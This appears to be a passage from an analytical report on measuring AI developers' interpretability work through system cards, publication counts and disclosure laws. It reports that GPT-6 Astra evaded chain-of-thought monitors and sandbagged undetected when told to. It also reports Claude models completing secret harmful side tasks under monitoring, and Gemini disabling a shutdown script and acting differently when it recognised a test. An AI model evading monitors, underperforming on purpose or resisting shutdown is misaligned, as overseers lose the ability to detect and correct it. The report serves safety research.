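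Anthropic says the destructive behaviour became much rarer and less severe by the final version, but it doesn't credit interpretability for that. Its researchers found it hard to trace the effects of post-training to particular features. In some cases they traced bad behaviour to particular training data, using techniques that included a simple search for key phrases. This evidence falls well short of showing that interpretability produced the whole improvement.

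Claude also did much of the sorting in this monitoring, which is a possible weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, warns about alignment tests generally that when a model's evaluators come from its own family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies when Claude helps decide which signals from inside Claude a person should review.

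Between these two cards, Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi quotes its main result on test recognition in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the relevant directions modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might therefore take part in misuse more readily than its tests suggested. But it also offered a more innocent explanation, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. thezvi thought finding out which was right shouldn't be very hard. The card has a method and a result, so it gets at least a 3.

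### OpenAI's classifiers and reasoning monitors

OpenAI has also put interpretability methods into a product. *Path to Astra*, its post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, mentions that the company added activation classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse for GPT-5.6, an earlier model. These classifiers are probes that run while people use the model.

These classifiers give GPT-5.6 a 4 under the rule for safeguards that read a model's internals. A stricter coder could reasonably object that they detect misuse by people and don't explain anything about the model. They still count here because they are probes, but Anthropic received its 4 for a different kind of work, in which its researchers learned something about a model and changed its training.

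The Astra card has a borderline case. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes using "probes" to identify refusals in tests of Astra's abilities. The company then counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The passage reaches level 2 if these probes read the model's internal activity, but it doesn't count if they are classifiers that read the model's written answers.

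OpenAI relies much more visibly on the model's reasoning text. It monitors all use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, and the internal version of this monitoring covers the model's full chain of thought. Alerts go to people who can stop the work.

However, OpenAI reports that these monitors have become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It notes that the evidence comes mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring.

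These results give OpenAI a good reason to invest more in studying internals, but they don't show that it has done so.

### Levels for each developer

The table has a separate column for chain-of-thought monitoring because the middle definition excludes it. That column uses the same five levels, applied to reasoning text instead of internals. A dash means that the card has no code in this column, which is different from a code of 0.

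| Developer | Model | Date | Internals | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 2024 | Probably below 3 | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | At least 3 | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | At least 2 | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | — | — |
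| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | — | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2025 | — | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 2026 | 4 (from a later post) | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At least 1 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5, 3 and 4 | 2025–2026 | — | — |
| Meta | Llama 4 and Muse Spark | 2025–2026 | — | — |
| xAI | Grok models | 2023–2026 | — | — |

Claude 3's level is inferred from the 2025 card, where Anthropic describes using tools from mechanistic interpretability in its evaluations for the first time. An earlier card could have included a simple probe, so the entry includes "probably".

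The two chain-of-thought codes for Anthropic come from similar tests, in which a model attempts a secret harmful task while another model monitors it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded unnoticed 43 percent of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, but Anthropic says monitoring was trivial when the reasoning was visible. Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time with its reasoning visible. Mythos Preview has the higher code because Anthropic describes that test's monitor as close to the one it uses internally.

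Anthropic's use of interpretability in preparing models clearly rose between 2024 and April 2026. This fits the growth in its published interpretability work in 2025 and is partly independent of it, since the cards describe work on specific products. The later "at least 2" for Mythos 5 doesn't indicate a decline, because it comes from one sentence in a summary. The scale also can't show further growth, since the next card would still get a 4 if Anthropic doubled the work it did for Mythos Preview.

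The table has no codes for OpenAI's cards from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show a trend for OpenAI. Anthropic's belief that its audit of Sonnet 4.5 was the first of its kind is some evidence that the earlier models GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 would score below 3. The evidence is weak because Anthropic may not know about all of its competitors' work, and a single probe experiment could earn a 3 without amounting to an audit.

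Some Gemini models have a safety report as well as a model card, and coders need to code the two together because a test could appear in either. Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro would count only in the chain-of-thought column.

### Why keyword counts mislead

Counting how often "interpretability" appears is much quicker than reading a card, but it can rank cards in the wrong order. The next table compares the white-box section of the Sonnet 4.5 card with the first four parts of the corresponding section of the Mythos Preview card. The counts include only the whole word, and the lengths are approximate.

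| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the passage | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Mentions of "interpretability" | 7 | 1 |
| Mentions per 10,000 words | 9 | 2 |
| Coded level of the card | 3 | 4 |

The passage on Sonnet 4.5 uses the word about four times as often, but Mythos Preview has the higher level. By 2026 Anthropic's researchers were mostly writing about particular tools, such as features and steering, and no longer had to introduce the field, so a falling count may mean that a method has become routine.

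Some mentions of interpretability have nothing to do with research on the model. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model fake search results about a scandal, which claimed that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The model sometimes left this claim out when it answered the user. A keyword count would include every mention of the team in that scenario, and a poorly designed program might even report that Anthropic had closed the team.

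It is just as easy to miss relevant work by searching only for "interpretability". That search would not find "activation classifiers" or "probes", though both can involve a model's internals. The opening safety overview of the Astra card doesn't contain the word "interpretability", but it refers to chains of thought eight times.

Dividing the number of mentions by the card's length creates a different problem, because the rate then depends on how much the card covers other subjects. The Sonnet 4.5 card has about 267,000 characters and the Mythos Preview card about 482,000, or roughly 41,000 and 74,000 words. Seven mentions would be 1.7 per 10,000 words in the first and 0.9 in the second, even if the interpretability work were identical. kingjinsight's summary of the Claude Opus 4.7 card lists 33 of the card's 232 pages as covering capabilities. Cutting those pages would raise the rate by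 about a sixth without any change in the research.

A card's length can also change after publication. Later in September 2026, OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card about two other models and a set of agents built on Astra. A rate calculated on launch day would therefore differ from one based on the October version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reprints the card's opening on a separate page, so a program that collected both would count the same text twice.

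Keywords still help the coder find the passages to read. A good search includes "white-box", "activation", "probe", "sparse autoencoder", "steering" and "representation" as well as "interpretability". The coder then reads each passage, applies the rules, and records the version date and the page that supports the code. If the search finds nothing, the coder should read the sections on alignment and safeguards before giving a 0.

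### Checking the codes with a second reader

One reader assigned the codes in the table, and a second reader would probably disagree about some of them. GPT-5.6 drops from 4 if activation classifiers don't count as interpretability. Mythos Preview drops to 3 if the reader requires an example of a training problem that Anthropic fixed. Astra could be a 1 or a 2, depending on what OpenAI means by "probes".

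As with classifying papers, both readers should code the same sample separately. The sample should include cards from every developer and some cards where the keyword search found nothing, so that the readers can find passages the search missed. Replacing company and model names would help a little, but an experienced reader could often still recognise the company from the card's style.

Simple percentage agreement is too generous, because two readers who guessed would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

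kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As an invented example, suppose two readers code 20 cards and agree on 15 of them.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards at this level, first reader | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cards at this level, second reader | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Chance agreement is (6×5 + 5×6 + 4×3 + 4×4 + 1×2) ÷ 20², or 0.225. Observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two codes are close, which suits this scale because confusing a 3 with a 4 is a smaller mistake than confusing a 0 with a 4.

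With only 20 cards, the 95 percent confidence interval for 15 agreements runs from 51 to 91 percent, so the readers could be fairly reliable or not much better than a coin toss. They can get more data by coding individual passages as well as whole cards. After measuring agreement, they should discuss their disagreements and clarify the rules, then test the new rules on cards that neither has coded.

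### When a card has no interpretability results

A missing test may reflect how a company writes its cards more than what its researchers did. Anthropic's recent cards include long transcripts, failed experiments and results its researchers consider inconclusive. A company that prefers short cards could run the same tests and leave them out, or describe them in a blog post, as OpenAI did with its activation classifiers. A coder should therefore check the posts and papers published around each launch and mark any code that depends on them.

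Companies can also give results more attention than they deserve. Describing an experiment on a model's internals makes a system card look thorough, even if a small group did the work in a week and nobody used the result. This is one reason to keep levels 3 and 4 separate.

Comparing a company's system card with its earlier ones avoids some of these differences in style. If three cards in a row have a white-box section and the fourth drops only that section, something has probably changed. It could be the research, the staff available before the launch, or the company's willingness to publish, which also depends on laws that require safety reports. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a company whose cards have never had such a section.

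## Telling less work from less disclosure

A company that keeps more of its interpretability research private can look just like one that does less research. Both publish fewer papers, release fewer tools and may write less about interpretability in their system cards. If Anthropic leads a paper count, for example, it could be because it does more research or because it is more willing to publish.

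A reader of Lennart Finke's study of safety publications thought this made his question impossible to answer from outside the companies. Finke asked whether choosing his public data more carefully would help, and said he would have expected successful results to be published after about six months. The reader replied that the question required non-public data, but said many leading companies were still good about publishing safety work, even when it was commercially useful.

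That last point helps a good deal here. Finke was measuring safety's share of everything a company publishes, so missing research on capabilities distorts his denominator. A trend in one company's interpretability work has no such denominator. It requires only that the publication rate, the share of its interpretability work that the company publishes, stays about the same:

published work = work done × publication rate

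If a company publishes half as many papers as before, and the share of its work that it publishes drops from 80 to 60 percent, then the amount of work has fallen by a third. For secrecy to explain the whole drop in papers, that share would have to fall to 40 percent. Outsiders don't know the share for any company, but they can look for signs that it has changed.

### Whether interpretability is worth hiding

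Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, and they also give a reason companies would want to. Most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, but technical researchers will, so good papers help a company hire. This fits Amodei's story about job candidates who chose Anthropic because of its interpretability work. A company gets little of this benefit from unpublished research.

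The same study also makes the best case for secrecy. A company that understands its models better can learn faster how training works and design more useful systems. Delaney and colleagues think this benefit is indirect and hard to predict, but potentially significant. Regulation could also make companies cautious about disclosure. If governments start requiring AI decisions to be explainable, a company with better interpretability tools will have an advantage over its competitors. It may also worry that disclosing those tools would encourage governments to impose burdensome rules sooner.

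The work companies have withheld so far suggests that the sensitivity of interpretability research depends on which model it studies and what it is used for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has told job applicants that the company strongly supports publishing such research, and that researchers can often remove sensitive details by repeating an experiment on an open model. It also warned them that some applied work would involve details of Gemini that they couldn't publish. Anthropic similarly released natural language autoencoders for open models but not for Claude.

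The argument that interpretability research is safe to publish is stronger for basic research on small or open models, which was most of the field in 2022, than for probes and audits built for a company's main product. As more of the work becomes applied, the publication rate should fall even if companies keep the same publication rules, and the paper count will increasingly understate how much interpretability work they do.

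### Reports of tighter publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, in which seven current and former research scientists describe tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

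Google DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Many outlets covered the new rules, including The Next Web in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), but they were repeating the Financial Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

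None of these accounts mentions interpretability specifically. A study of Gemini's internals could easily be held back for making Gemini look bad. But the company's researchers have published a finding that Gemini sometimes disabled a shutdown script, and evidence that it can behave worse when it recognises a test, because it treats the test as one of strategy. So the review doesn't block everything critical, though outsiders can't see what it did block.

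Finke wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to be finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This second-hand account supports both explanations, because having fewer resources reduces the work researchers do, while being refused permission reduces only how much of it they publish.

Meta tightened its publication rules later in 2025. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that research from the company's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) needed an additional review before publication. Some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. heise's *FAIR* describes a plan for the lab's scientists to spend more time on products and less on publishing, but also quotes Meta's denial that it had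 prevented anyone from publishing.

The new review probably doesn't explain why Meta's safety papers on the Future of Life Institute's list fell from five in 2024 to one in 2025. The review seems to have begun around September, when most of the year was over. FAIR also works on many subjects, and the reports don't mention interpretability.

beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of a Wired report in which four people say OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI says it only expanded the economic research team's scope. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had already said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according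 to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

These complaints don't apply to OpenAI's interpretability research. In December 2025 the company opened its alignment blog to publish work that had previously gone unpublished, so it may have become more guarded about economics and more open about alignment at about the same time.

There seems to be no comparable report about Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but a company can publish less without a formal rule or a public dispute. Amodei's 2025 plan to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage gives Anthropic a motive to withhold some of its best results. The clearest example of withheld results so far is the private autoencoders for Claude.

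Withheld research can also mislead people who study companies' priorities. Strauss and colleagues conclude from published papers that business incentives increasingly shape what companies research. They may be right, but the same topics would be missing from the published papers if a company studied its products' failings and kept the results private.

### Four checks on a falling count

A company's interpretability output can fall for three main reasons: the company cuts the work, moves the same people to other problems, or publishes less of what they do. The table shows what an outsider would expect to see in each case.

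| Check | The company cut the work | It moved people to other work | It published less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its other research fall equally? | No, unless it cut everything | No, and the same people's other output may rise | Yes, if the new rules cover all research |
| Did interpretability staff leave or move? | They left or joined unrelated teams | They stayed but changed projects | Neither |
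| Do system cards mention unpublished methods? | Rarely | Sometimes, if the new work is applied | Often |
| Does the missing work appear later? | No | No | Yes, unless the company blocked it for good |

The first check depends on a fair comparison, such as other safety research on language models, which publication reviewers would treat much like interpretability research. Steady output in nuclear fusion research wouldn't help explain why interpretability papers fell, because an embargo on generative AI papers wouldn't affect it.

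For the second check, an analyst can list everyone who signed the company's interpretability papers before the decline and look up where they are now. A team's work can continue after the team is disbanded. When OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI, it moved the staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). The economic research group continued under the company's chief economist, so an observer who noticed only the disbanding would have overstated the loss.

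The third check is for work that a paper count misses. A system card that describes a new probe or dictionary without citing a paper shows that the company is still doing research it hasn't published. Posts about safeguards can also show this, as OpenAI's did for its activation classifiers. A card with nothing about model internals is much weaker evidence, for the reasons in the previous section.

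A publication delay should show up as a temporary fall in output. Suppose Hazel, an invented company, finishes one paper a month and in January starts holding every new paper for six months. It publishes nothing until July, so its total for the year drops from 12 to 6. If it keeps finishing papers at the same pace, it publishes 12 again the next year. If the total stays at 6 for a second year, the delay can't be the reason, and Hazel must be doing less work or blocking papers permanently.

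### Google DeepMind's shift away from reverse-engineering

In the earlier table of eleven outputs, Google DeepMind's attempts to advance reverse-engineering fell from three in 2024 to none in 2025. Its 2025 output is a good case for these checks because the Financial Times story offers an obvious alternative to the team's own explanation.

The team's outputs outside the narrow definition rose from one to five in the same table. The company's safety papers on the Future of Life Institute's list fell from 11 to 9, a change well within chance. A general clampdown on publishing should have reduced both. It would also be odd for a clampdown to target sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma, an open model, while allowing studies of Gemini's misbehaviour.

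The evidence on staff mostly suggests that people changed projects. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on Gemma Scope in 2024 and on both of the team's tests of SAEs in 2025. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still names Neel Nanda as the leader of the company's AGI safety team's interpretability work and says the team moved most of that effort away from SAEs. But these two cases don't show how many other people left.

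Company-wide figures are little help with such a small team. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki Data, which found that about two researchers and engineers joined Google DeepMind for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. If any of them were interpretability researchers, some of Google DeepMind's loss would later appear as growth at Anthropic.

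This report doesn't code the company's system cards, but the July 2026 summary contains the kind of evidence needed for the third check. The interpretability researchers helped put probes into Gemini's defences against misuse and published only some of what they learned. They also built automated agents that compare versions of a model, and several alignment projects inside the company have used these agents. Shah and Farquhar say most of the wider safety team's work on safeguards is unpublished.

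The public record therefore understates the team's applied work on internals. That doesn't show that reverse-engineering continued in secret, and there is some reason to think it didn't. According to the same summary, the group studying debate between AI systems has put most of its effort into experiments it hasn't published yet. Researchers who disclosed that would probably have disclosed unpublished work on SAEs too, instead of writing that they had mostly moved on from them.

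The fourth check adds Gemma Scope 2, which came out in December 2025, just after the table of eleven outputs ends. Including it raises the narrow count for 2025 from two to three, the same as in 2024. It also raises the number of attempts to advance reverse-engineering from none to one, which is still fewer than in 2024.

A six-month embargo on work the team finished in 2025 would have ended by July 2026. Shah and Farquhar mention no other SAE releases from the period in their summary that month. They cover only a selection of the team's work, so they could have left out a minor paper, but they would be unlikely to miss a large backlog.

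On balance, the fall in reverse-engineering looks like a real change of topic, and secrecy hides part of the applied work that replaced it. The checks can't rule out that staff was also cut modestly. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect the safety team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, so the paper count may well fall further even without a staff cut.

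### Companies with no published safety research

The Future of Life Institute's list has no safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai between January 2023 and May 2026. Recording zero investment for each company would be wrong, because Z.ai has reported having safety staff and the institute credits it with building some safety research into its products.

A count of zero papers is an imprecise measure even of how often a company publishes. A company that published 0.9 safety papers a year on average would have about a 5 percent chance of publishing none in the 41 months covered by the list, so a zero is compatible with a rate of up to roughly one paper a year. At the ratio estimated earlier for Anthropic, about half a paper per safety researcher per year, that rate would correspond to around two safety researchers, though a company that rarely publishes could have many more.

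DeepSeek and Mistral have published technical papers about how they build their models, so a general policy of secrecy doesn't convincingly explain their lack of safety papers. They probably do little safety research of the kind the list covers. xAI publishes much less research of any kind, so its lack of safety papers is weaker evidence that it does little safety research.

xAI reported only four safety staff in July 2025, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This finding doesn't prove that xAI has no safety staff, but together with the 2025 figure it makes a large hidden interpretability team very unlikely.

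The best entry for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral is "no public evidence", with a note on how likely it is that the company does some interpretability work. An industry average should leave them out, because treating an unknown as zero would pull the average down. There is also too little evidence to estimate a trend for them. If DeepSeek published its first interpretability paper in 2027, its count would rise from zero to one, but the research could have started years earlier.

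### What disclosure rules require

Laws could fill some of these gaps in disclosure, but current ones mostly require companies to report how they manage risk, not how much research they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require them to disclose how many safety researchers they employ or how much they spend on research.

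SB 53 may still affect the indicators. A developer that used a white-box audit to assess a catastrophic risk might describe it in the required report, even if it had never published one before. Its system cards would then seem to show more interpretability work from 2026 onwards, though only the disclosure had changed. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, which might include details of a probe used to catch attackers.

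The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering investment. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks suitable staff, money and computing power. But this commitment applies to risk management in general, so a company could meet it without employing any interpretability researchers. The detailed documents go to the EU's AI Office, while the public sees summaries at most, so the regulator could learn more than outsiders about a company's resources, but not necessarily how much goes to interpretability.

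New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as the California law does. Neither law requires companies to publish their research budgets. Other measures, such as Illinois' SB 315, would help track research investment only if they required a figure for staff, money or computing power and separated research from other safety work. A requirement to describe "safety practices" would not produce a number comparable from year to year.

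Companies have responded to the American and European deadlines by publishing more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks or updated existing ones. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical risk thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. These are much closer to the purpose of the laws than the size of a research team is.
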